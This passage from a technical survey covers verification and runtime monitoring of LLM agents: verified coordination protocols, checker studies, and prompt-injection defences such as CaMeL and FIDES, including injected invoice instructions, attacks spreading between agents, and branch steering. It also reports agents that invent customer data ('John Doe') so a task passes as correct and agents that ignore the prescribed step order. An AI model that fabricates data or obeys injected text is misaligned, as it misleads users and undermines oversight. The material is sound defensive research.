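The other 18 protocols needed between one and four repairs. The final check took less than a minute for every task and less than a second for most.

Of the 29 failed checks, 20 found a deadlock. In seven of these, an agent committed to waiting for one particular message before it was clear which message would come. In six, a central agent stopped after a fixed number of messages, although a failed tool call had caused another agent to send one more. In the payment system, an approver that stops after three proposals would cause the same problem if an executor had to resubmit one of them. Letting the approver finish only after every executor reports that it is done fixes this. The remaining failures were five searches that ran out of time, three syntax errors and one message that no agent collected.

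Tasks that involved only locks passed on the first attempt in all nine cases, including one with seven dining philosophers. Claude gave the locks a fixed order, which is a textbook solution. Designing a protocol in advance appears to be much easier for a language model than improvising one during the task, although Hasan and BusiReddyGari used different models. Locks did cause trouble in tasks that also involved messages. In one hard task, a developer agent held the code repository and waited for the build server, while a testing agent held the build server and waited for the repository.

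By default, the formal model allows at most three messages in a queue, and the checker treats a fourth as a violation rather than ignoring it. If the limit works as described, a protocol that passes never has more than three messages waiting in any queue, so a higher limit could not reveal anything new. Xia and colleagues rechecked the five hard tasks with the most channels at limits of three, five and seven. Four passed at every limit, which is consistent with that reasoning. The fifth timed out at every limit, even with five minutes, so its original pass must have depended on a lower limit or a simpler version of the protocol.

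### Verified protocols at run time

The agents do not execute the verified programs but receive them as part of their written instructions. Xia and colleagues compared four arrangements that differ in how much the surrounding code enforces:

- **Chat-only:** the agents coordinate in a shared chat room, without locks, channels or a protocol.
- **Prompt-only:** the agents receive the verified protocol as instructions, along with tools for locks and messages, but no code checks whether they keep to the permitted channels and resources.
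- **Topology-monitored:** a run-time monitor also rejects any message or lock request that the list from the first stage does not allow. It does not check the order of steps.
- **Mediator-enforced:** a central program carries out all lock and message operations on behalf of the agents, so they cannot depart from the protocol.

Each arrangement ran 432 times with GPT-5 mini, with three runs of every task without injected faults, three with one fault and three with two. The tasks took place in simulations with a list of objectives. In the table below, a livelock is a state in which agents keep acting but make no progress. Contention is the share of tool calls in which an agent tried to use something that another agent was holding.

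| Arrangement | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met all objectives | Deadlock or livelock | Contention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 61.2% |
| Prompt-only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% | 7.3% |
| Topology-monitored | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
| Mediator-enforced | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The monitored agents still stalled in 8.8% of runs, although the model checker had shown that their protocols could not deadlock. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the monitor not enforcing the order of steps. An agent told to take lock A and then lock B could take them in the opposite order. The monitor accepts both requests because each is permitted, but the agent may then block another agent that follows the instructions. The proof assumes that agents, which are part of the environment here, follow their programs, and the models sometimes violated that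 assumption. The checker did not look for livelocks, so some of the stalls may also be livelocks that the protocols themselves allow.

In the 432 monitored runs, code enforced mutual exclusion with locks and none were violated, whereas chat-only agents committed 879 lock violations.

The mediator had the fewest stalls, but its agents met all objectives in only 44.7% of runs. When a tool failed in a way the protocol did not provide for, the mediator had no way to continue, whereas agents under the monitor could try something else. The mediator's agents still met 78.4% of the objectives on average, so many runs stopped after meeting most of them. The size of this shortfall depends on how often tools fail, and two thirds of the runs contained injected faults. Strict enforcement leaves work unfinished whenever the protocol omits a case, which may be acceptable in a payment system, since an unpaid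 bill is usually easier to put right than a wrong payment.

### How much the model checking contributed

The comparison of the four arrangements does not isolate the effect of verification, because three of them used verified protocols. Xia and colleagues report that using a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, lowered the average share of objectives met by about 15 percentage points with the monitor or the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points in the other two arrangements. They credit the verified protocol with preventing about half the loss. But the prompt-only agents had the protocol too, so the difference may come from enforcement.

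A separate experiment better isolates the effect of verification. For 15 tasks, the researchers ran two versions of the protocol under the same monitor, one that had passed the model checker and one that had failed. Deadlocks and livelocks occurred in 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) with the failed versions and 19 of 135 (14.1%) with the verified ones. The average share of objectives met rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest without injected faults and larger with them, as would be expected if the repaired errors lie mostly in retries and other rare paths. The result applies to protocols in which the checker had found errors. Thirty of the 48 protocols passed the first check and were left unchanged.

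In the task with the repository and the build server, tests could easily have missed such an error. The failed protocol allowed a deadlock, but none occurred in nine runs. Without injected faults, the failed and repaired versions both met every objective. With one fault, the failed version met 79.2% of them, and with two faults 70.8%, while the repaired version still met all of them.

Xia and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and chose tasks in which coordination is the main difficulty, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a typical mix of work. Only one model designed the protocols, and the two that carried out the tasks were small. The far stronger models now available might follow the step order more reliably, which would reduce the stalls, but they might also need less help from a verified protocol.

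The checker also did not test liveness properties. The researchers left them out because some legitimate protocols may run forever, for instance when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft. A protocol can therefore pass even if one agent waits indefinitely while the others carry on.

Repairs can also change the task. When the search took too long, Claude sometimes simplified the protocol by removing branches or retries. The simpler protocol then passed, but it no longer covered everything the original was meant to do. In the experiment with 15 tasks, the benefit was clear when the original problem was a deadlock and mixed when the search had run out of time. No automatic step compares the repaired protocol with the task description, so a person would have to notice what is missing.

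Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor should also record each agent's progress through its program. It could then enforce the order of steps and prevent the stalls that occur when agents depart from that order. But the protocols would need a branch for every tool failure that agents now handle by improvising, or the agents would get stuck, as they did under the mediator.

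## Experiments with run-time checks on actions and data flow

The monitor in the TraceFix experiment rejected forbidden messages and lock requests but did not enforce the order of steps. A run-time monitor can also enforce order if it records past events. Such a monitor needs no protocol written in advance, so it suits agents that choose each step as they go.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program has taken so far and can only stop the program. The monitor has to stop the program as soon as those steps break the rule, because the program may end before later steps put things right. It also has to reject any bad run after a finite number of steps. Such a monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, not liveness properties such as "every approved bill is eventually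 paid".

In one of Schneider's examples, a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, where it stops the program if the program tries to send a message. For the budget rule, the monitor's state would be the total of payments and open claims.

The theorem's converse is false, because a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties. "No supplier waits more than 30 days" is a safety property, but if the monitor stops the program, the supplier is still waiting to be paid. A monitor that can also take actions can do somewhat more, such as passing an unpaid bill to a person on day 25, but it cannot make the planner produce a correct proposal.

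Noninterference is defined by comparing several runs, so a monitor that observes only one run cannot enforce it exactly. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference, such as "send nothing to outsiders after reading the bank balance", but that rule also blocks harmless messages.

### What someone must prove about the monitor

A proof that a monitor enforces the budget rule must show that every payment passes through the monitor, and that the condition the monitor checks implies the rule in the specification, even when two executors request payments at the same time. It must also show that the planner cannot change the monitor's code, rules or records, because a planner that can edit the file containing the budget limit can raise the limit.

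Special rule languages help with the second task because they keep the rules short and separate from the rest of the agent. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduces one in which users and organizations write their own constraints for language-model agents. In the payment system, a rule might block any call to the payment function whose payee is not in the supplier register.

### Blocked actions and completed tasks

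A monitor can prevent a forbidden action without helping the agent finish its task. Dantas and colleagues' review cites a case in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both correct and safe in most settings. The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), and the details in that paper considerably change what they mean.

The experiment used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. The agents must follow written policies, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an order. Sah and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, three times each, with two small open-weight models. The first arrangement had no checker, the second added a planning step and a checker with general instructions, and the third also gave the checker the domain's policies. The table compares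 the first and third arrangements.

| Model and domain | Correct, no checker | Correct and safe, no checker | Correct, policy checker | Correct and safe, policy checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

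The rate of safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a checker, so blocking did not cause the low rate. The checkers usually raised it slightly, to at most 5.3% with general instructions.

Most of the correct results were unsafe because the agents invented information. In one retail task without a checker, the customer was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the simulated shop accepted this, and the task ended with the correct result. Agents also recovered poorly after a rejection by the checker or an error from a tool, completing between 6% and 26% of such tasks, depending on the setting. In one successful recovery, the checker rejected a flight change because the agent had not verified the customer's identity. The agent then asked for the missing details and finished the task safely.

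The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in retail, and it is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The researchers found invented or ungrounded data in 93.7% of that model's retail runs. Yet when a checker was used, it intervened in only half of the model's retail runs, and the study mentions only three safety rejections among them. The checker probably missed many more violations than the 94% figure implies.

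This checker also would not meet the requirements for a proof. It is the same language model in another role, and after three rejections in a row the system carries out the latest proposal anyway. That happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs, so it barely affected the results, but it means the checker cannot guarantee that a rejected proposal is never carried out. Agents with a checker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, partly because of the added planning step.

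Sah and colleagues suggest replacing part of the checker with code that rejects any identifier the agent did not obtain earlier in the session. This would have stopped the "John Doe" lookup. They did not test the idea, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short Python checks on tool arguments and database records improved both safety and task success. Without such checks, a forbidden change could corrupt the database with no error message and make the task impossible to complete.

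### Predicting danger in household tasks

Some dangers build up through individually harmless actions, as when a household robot turns on the stove, leaves the kitchen and starts another job. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that tries to predict such situations. For each task, they recorded 30 runs of a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. They described each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and estimated how often one combination of facts leads to another. During a new run, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

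| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, the figure Dantas and colleagues cite. Warning the agent did better on both measures than stopping it at a threshold of 0.5, because a warned agent can correct its plan and continue. But the agent can ignore the warning, so this version does not enforce safe behaviour.

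Dantas and colleagues caution that the guarantees of run-time monitors cover only single steps or short horizons. Wang and colleagues' monitor looks further ahead, but its predictions are not guaranteed. They assume that what happens next depends only on the current facts, not on how the agent reached them. They calculate that a statistical guarantee for the household tests would have required at least 530 recorded runs instead of 30. Their method avoids some of the hand-written rules that AgentSpec requires for each domain, but experts still have to define which states are unsafe.

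### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Checks on single actions are a weak defence against prompt injection, because a payment an attacker requested can look exactly like one the user requested. Data-flow designs therefore track where each value came from. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text, and writes a program that fixes the plan. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs this program. When the program needs information from an untrusted document, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools. For the request "pay the bill in invoice.txt", a simplified program might be:

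```
text = read_file("invoice.txt")
bill = quarantined_model("extract payee and amount", text)
pay(bill.payee, bill.amount)
```

Suppose the invoice contains the sentence "Also change the account password". The quarantined model may read it, but the privileged model never sees it, and the program has no step that changes a password. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls in its program, and that program depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which existing branch the program takes, but cannot add a new one.

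The invoice could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's name as the payee. The interpreter therefore labels every value with its sources and who may read it, and any value computed from it inherits these labels. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels and allows or denies the call. A policy that accepts payees only from the user or the supplier register would block this payment.

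CaMeL was released without a proof that its interpreter enforces such policies. Garby and colleagues found a second leak in addition to the one in its label tracking. When a policy blocks a program, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter can start another attempt. Whether an attempt is blocked may depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time. The interpreter's labels cannot prevent this because they do not cover the code that starts the new attempts.

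### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes office work, banking, travel and Slack messages. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no attacks, CaMeL completed 49 tasks (51%). In 22 of the other 48, the program ran but did not do what the user wanted. The policies blocked most of the remaining 26. Garby and colleagues report that enabling the policies halves CaMeL's completion rate on the banking tasks.

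Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the two-model design without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Using CaMeL for every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Most failures occurred because the program had to set its steps before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a file missing can look elsewhere, but a CaMeL program can do so only if the privileged model included that fallback when writing it.

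### FIDES and the choice of what to hide

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built on their labelled agent loop, lets the model choose its actions one at a time. FIDES passes trusted tool results to the model. If a result would make the conversation untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model extract something from it, or open it. Opening it makes the conversation untrusted, and one policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments. Another policy allows a message only if all its recipients may read the data it contains.

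The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| System | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
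| FIDES, no policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding data helped recover some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked, except in travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

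The result of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the AgentDojo benchmark used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it may trust a field that an attacker can change.

Garby and colleagues also built an agent on their verified interpreter and tested it on the banking tasks. With its checks always on, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

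### Groups of agents

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail in a group even if every agent uses CaMeL. One agent may hold text as untrusted data and then include it in a message to another. The second agent treats the message as a request from its user, so its privileged model reads the untrusted text as an instruction. The researchers prove that this problem affects every hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that users can request any two tool calls in which the second uses the result of the first.

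Their repair, multi-CaMeL, divides each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Such data must go in the variables, which keep their labels and are hidden from the receiving agent's privileged model. Across five models, with 949 attacked runs for each model and arrangement, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance benchmark, the new rule lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

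Most of the successful attacks were against older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so these attacks are weak evidence of how much protection the newest models need. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public test. The argument for multi-CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on the attacks tested, but it covers only agents arranged in a tree, each with a single parent. It also assumes the interpreter tracks labels correctly, and the current interpreter inherits CaMeL's gap in label tracking.

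### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL produces a complete program, so other code can examine it before it runs. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite-state machine and uses a model checker to search its possible runs. If the checker finds a violation, the privileged model receives the counterexample and revises the program. CaMeLoT can check liveness properties, such as "every incident ticket is eventually resolved or escalated", because Schneider's theorem applies to monitors that see only the steps already taken, not to checks of a complete program.

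In a simulated security office, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues wrote, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favours CaMeLoT because the researchers deliberately chose mostly rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. Most of the others depend on facts that are unknown until the program runs, such as who can currently read a shared file, so the run-time checks are still necessary. The model checker can establish that a plan always reaches the step "resolve incident", but not that the incident is over.

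### Harmful actions that the rules permit

An attacker who cannot add a step to a plan may still trigger a harmful step already in it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and calls this attack branch steering. For example, a fake button can lead the quarantined model to report something false, and the program then takes the wrong branch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes fixing the permitted websites, tools and arguments for each branch in advance. If nothing but untrusted content could settle a condition, the planner asks the user for clarification before committing to the plan. These measures limit the damage but do not ensure that the agent takes the right branch.

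Other errors occur without an attacker. In one banking task, the user asked FIDES to change the password if any transaction looked suspicious. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious because its amount was large, without reading the hidden description, and changed the password. The policy permitted the change because the amount was trusted data. In several of the maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program that had called it continued normally.

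The guarantees also depend on the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies in their experiments, so their agents had no protection against an invoice that changes only the payee. If a company's policy marks every file in the user's folder as trusted, the interpreter will follow that policy and allow payment of a forged invoice saved there.

CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' tests, a user in a hurry told the agent to disconnect a computer from the network without the required approval. The simplified version of CaMeL accepted the resulting plan, while CaMeLoT rejected it because it broke the office's rule about approvals. An organization can use such rules to catch user mistakes it has anticipated. But if a user enters the wrong supplier's name and that supplier is in the register, every label is correct and the payment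 goes through.

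## Learned components: verified networks, statistical bounds and proposed whole-system guarantees

Proofs about coordination code treat a learned component as a source of arbitrary outputs. For some small neural networks, researchers can also prove facts about the outputs and use those facts in a proof about the whole system. For larger networks, they have to rely on testing, which supports weaker conclusions.

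### Bounds on a network's outputs

After training, a neural network is a fixed function. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function, most often ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Rice's theorem is no obstacle here, because such a calculation always finishes. A verification problem consists of a set of inputs *X*, a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and the claim

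- for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*.

For an image classifier, *X* might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one brightness step out of 255 in each pixel, and *Y* might contain the outputs that give the correct label the highest score. Researchers call this property local robustness. *X* contains too many images to test one at a time, so verification tools calculate bounds instead.

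Take a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂.

Each neuron's value is between 0 and 1, so *y* is between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove that *y* ≤ 1, which is true because the two neurons are never active together. The tool can split the problem at *x* = 0, a method called branch and bound. On the right half, *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ is at most 1. On the left half, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so *y* ≤ 1 in both. Every neuron that might be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could require up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. The best tools need far fewer because they also track how each neuron's value depends on the input, which often shows whether a neuron is active without a split.

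Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. No known algorithm is fast for every such network, and one exists only if P = NP. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. The clause "*a* or not *b* or *c*", for instance, becomes

- 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*),

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, provided each variable is 0 or 1. Further neurons rule out fractional values: for *a* between 0 and 1, *a* − ReLU(2*a* − 1) is zero only at the two ends. A tool that could quickly verify every network could therefore quickly solve every logical puzzle of this kind. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes 100 networks built on this principle, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition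 (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The correct answers are known in advance, so these networks reveal errors in the tools.

Katz and colleagues tested their tool on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that recommend turns to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible recommendation. One of the ten properties they checked is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on the same networks.

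### What current tools can verify

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The competition grew to 13 tools and 30 sets in 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

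The networks varied widely in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small quadrotor | 275 | The aircraft returns to a stable state |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Variants of a sentence keep the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Recommendations suit the situation |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 |

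A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. If only one pixel of an image can change, most neurons in even a large network stay either active or inactive, so the verifier has few cases to check separately.

Making a network's robustness provable also reduces its accuracy. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers to make their robustness provable. The table gives results for three of them, with the permitted change measured in brightness steps out of 255.

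| Image collection | Permitted change | Correct label | Correct label and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

Ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 checks across Kaulen's six networks, even with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

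Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN did so once. The competition does not require proofs that another program can check, so the verification tool is part of the trusted computing base. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal. Many tools also reason about exact real numbers, whereas a running network rounds at every step, so a property proved by a very narrow margin may not hold when the network runs.

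### Why language models are harder

GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two small models in Sah and colleagues' experiment, has about 145 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16. The vision transformers in the competition have the same basic design as language models, but they have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. A language model also adds each token it produces to its input, so a bound on a whole answer has to cover hundreds or thousands of passes through the network. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, calls the weights of even small language models "completely intractable to reason about".

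Even with faster tools, a property can be proved only if someone can write down *X* and *Y*. This is possible for ACAS Xu, where "straight ahead" is a range of angles and "clear of conflict" is one of five outputs. Nobody can do it for the planner in the payment system, because *X* would have to contain every invoice that a supplier or a fraudster might write, and *Y* every correct reading of each invoice. Some properties of the planner can be written as formulas, for example that every token's probability is between 0 and 1, but the company gains nothing from proving them.

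Local robustness requires only that small changes to an input leave a known answer the same, so nobody has to define the right answer. For text, however, someone has to define a small change. Researchers have done this for the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP, one of which recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. They generated variants of each example sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase it. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a list of numbers. The researchers then drew the smallest box around these points in a 30-dimensional space, and the verification tools tried to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

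Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but many of them correspond to no sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may lie outside the box. Sentence-BERT itself is not verified, and the verified part has only 4,000 parameters. The designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems. A proof can then show that the filter's verdict stays the same throughout certain boxes but, as with Codex's reviewer, not that the verdict is right.

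### Contracts between a network and the rest of the system

A proof about a whole system does not need every detail of a network. It can use a contract: if the network's error stays within a stated limit, the system is safe. Suppose an aircraft taxis along a centre line and must stay within 5 metres of it. Let *x* be its distance from the line, positive on one side and negative on the other. A network estimates *x* from a camera image with an error *e* of at most *ε*. Every second the controller removes a fifth of the estimated distance, while wind pushes the aircraft sideways by *d*, which is at most *w* in either direction. One second later the distance is

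- *x*′ = *x* − 0.2(*x* + *e*) + *d*, so |*x*′| ≤ 0.8|*x*| + 0.2*ε* + *w*.

If |*x*| ≤ *B* now and *B* ≥ *ε* + 5*w*, then |*x*′| ≤ *B*. As with the budget rule, induction extends this to every later second. With *w* = 0.4 metres, an aircraft that starts within 5 metres of the line stays there as long as the network's error never exceeds 3 metres. This holds even for the worst errors within that limit, such as errors that are always in the direction of the wind.

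Someone still has to show that the network keeps its side of the contract. The set of all images that a camera could take from 2 metres left of the line has no formula. The best-known research on this problem concerns TaxiNet, a network that steers an aircraft from camera images. Researchers replaced the camera with a second network, a generator trained to produce such images. It receives the aircraft's position and heading, along with two numbers that stand for variation in the surroundings. In the VNN-COMP version, the generator and the controller form one network with these four numbers as its only inputs. The tools have to prove, for each region of positions and headings, that the steering output *y* satisfies

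- *Ax* + *b* + *l* ≤ *y* ≤ *Ax* + *b* + *u*,

where *x* is the position and heading, *Ax* + *b* is a simple linear formula, and *l* and *u* are fixed margins. A proof about the aircraft's path can then use the formula and its margins in place of the network.

The result covers only images that the generator can produce. If its training images included no wet tarmac or low sun, the proof probably does not cover those conditions. Another VNN-COMP problem checks whether a generator of this type shows a car at about the intended distance, but the component that judges the distance is also a trained network.

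More recent closed-loop problems use networks to represent the proof. In Cersyve, a set of nine control tasks, a second network called a safety certificate marks some states as safe. The tools must show that every marked state obeys the safety limits and that, from any marked state, the controller always leads to another. These conditions make "the state is marked" an inductive invariant, found by training rather than by a person. The networks have at most about 4,000 parameters, and a state consists of two to six numbers. In the quadrotor problem, a small network also approximates the laws of motion, so a proof about a real quadrotor would need a bound on the approximation error.

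### Error rates over many steps

Engineers usually have a measured error rate for a language model, rather than a guaranteed limit on its errors. Small error rates add up over long tasks. If each step independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, this is about 63%.

The number of trials limits how small an error rate testing can establish. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/*n*. The last column of the table uses this rule.

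| Error rate per step | Chance of an error in 1,000 steps | Flawless trials needed to support the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 300,000 |

A thousand steps without an error support an error rate of at most 0.3%. At 0.3%, the next thousand steps would have a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads one invoice from a supplier may misread all of that supplier's invoices. If each of a task's 1,000 steps has an error rate of 0.1%, the share of tasks containing an error could be anywhere from 0.1%, when all steps succeed or fail together, to 100%, when no two errors occur in the same task. It is safer to count whole tasks as trials, because 300 flawless tasks support a failure rate of at most 1% per task however the steps are related. The tasks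 must still be independent of each other and typical of later use.

Statistical methods can also replace proofs for networks that are too large to verify. NNV, one of the tools in VNN-COMP, has a mode that estimates a network's range of outputs from samples. This mode handles larger networks and inputs, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

### Inputs that an adversary chooses

Both calculations assume that inputs arrive at random from the same source as in the tests, but an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose that one invoice layout in a million makes the planner swap two suppliers' bank details. A test with 300,000 random invoices would have a 74% chance of missing this layout, in which case the company would conclude that the error rate is at most 0.001%. A fraudster who finds the layout, perhaps by experimenting with the same model at home, can then use it for every invoice, and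 each one will succeed. The true error rate on ordinary invoices is even lower than the company's bound, but that bound doesn't limit the fraudster's success rate.

Searching for bad inputs is better than sampling at random, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist. Some networks in one VNN-COMP benchmark contain counterexamples that the standard search method, which repeatedly changes the input in the most damaging direction, is unlikely to find. The benchmark is designed to catch verification tools that wrongly declare these networks safe.

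A proved bound covers every input in the verified region, including any an attacker picks, but an attacker can also choose an input outside the region. For example, a proof that a road-sign classifier tolerates any change of one brightness step does not cover a sticker placed on the sign.

### Verified fallbacks

The Simplex arrangement lets an unverified controller run a system as long as a simpler, verified controller can still bring it to safety. A monitor switches to the verified controller before recovery becomes impossible. For example, a vehicle might be travelling at 10 metres per second towards a barrier, with braking as its verified fallback. Braking slows it by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. The monitor checks once a second, and the learned controller can accelerate by at most 1 metre per second every second. In the worst case, the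 vehicle covers 10.5 metres before the next check and reaches 11 metres per second. It then needs another 30.25 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore leave the learned controller in control for another second only if the barrier is at least 40.75 metres away.

The proof treats the learned controller as a nondeterministic choice, so it holds for any network. It also requires the system to predict only a short way ahead. Nora Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that, in the black-box Simplex variant, the system predicts whether about two more steps would take it out of the region from which the fallback can recover, and switches to the fallback if so.

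Many agent actions have no equivalent of the brake. No verified program can retrieve an email that revealed the company's spending limit, and the bank may not return money that has reached a fraudster. Stopping can also do harm, for example when an agent has moved only half of a database to a new server. The payment function can safely refuse a payment, but refusing doesn't reverse payments already sent.

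Engineers can make some actions recoverable. If the company holds every payment for a day before sending it, cancellation is a safe fallback during that day, but the monitor has to detect a wrong payment before the day ends. A formula for the braking distance determines when to intervene in the vehicle, but no such formula exists for a payment to a supplier who delivered nothing, so the company depends on a person or another model to notice.

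### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending formal guarantees from code to the effects of an AI system on the world. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen as a result of any given output of the AI system;
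- a safety specification, which defines which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which has to prove that an output meets the specification according to the world model.

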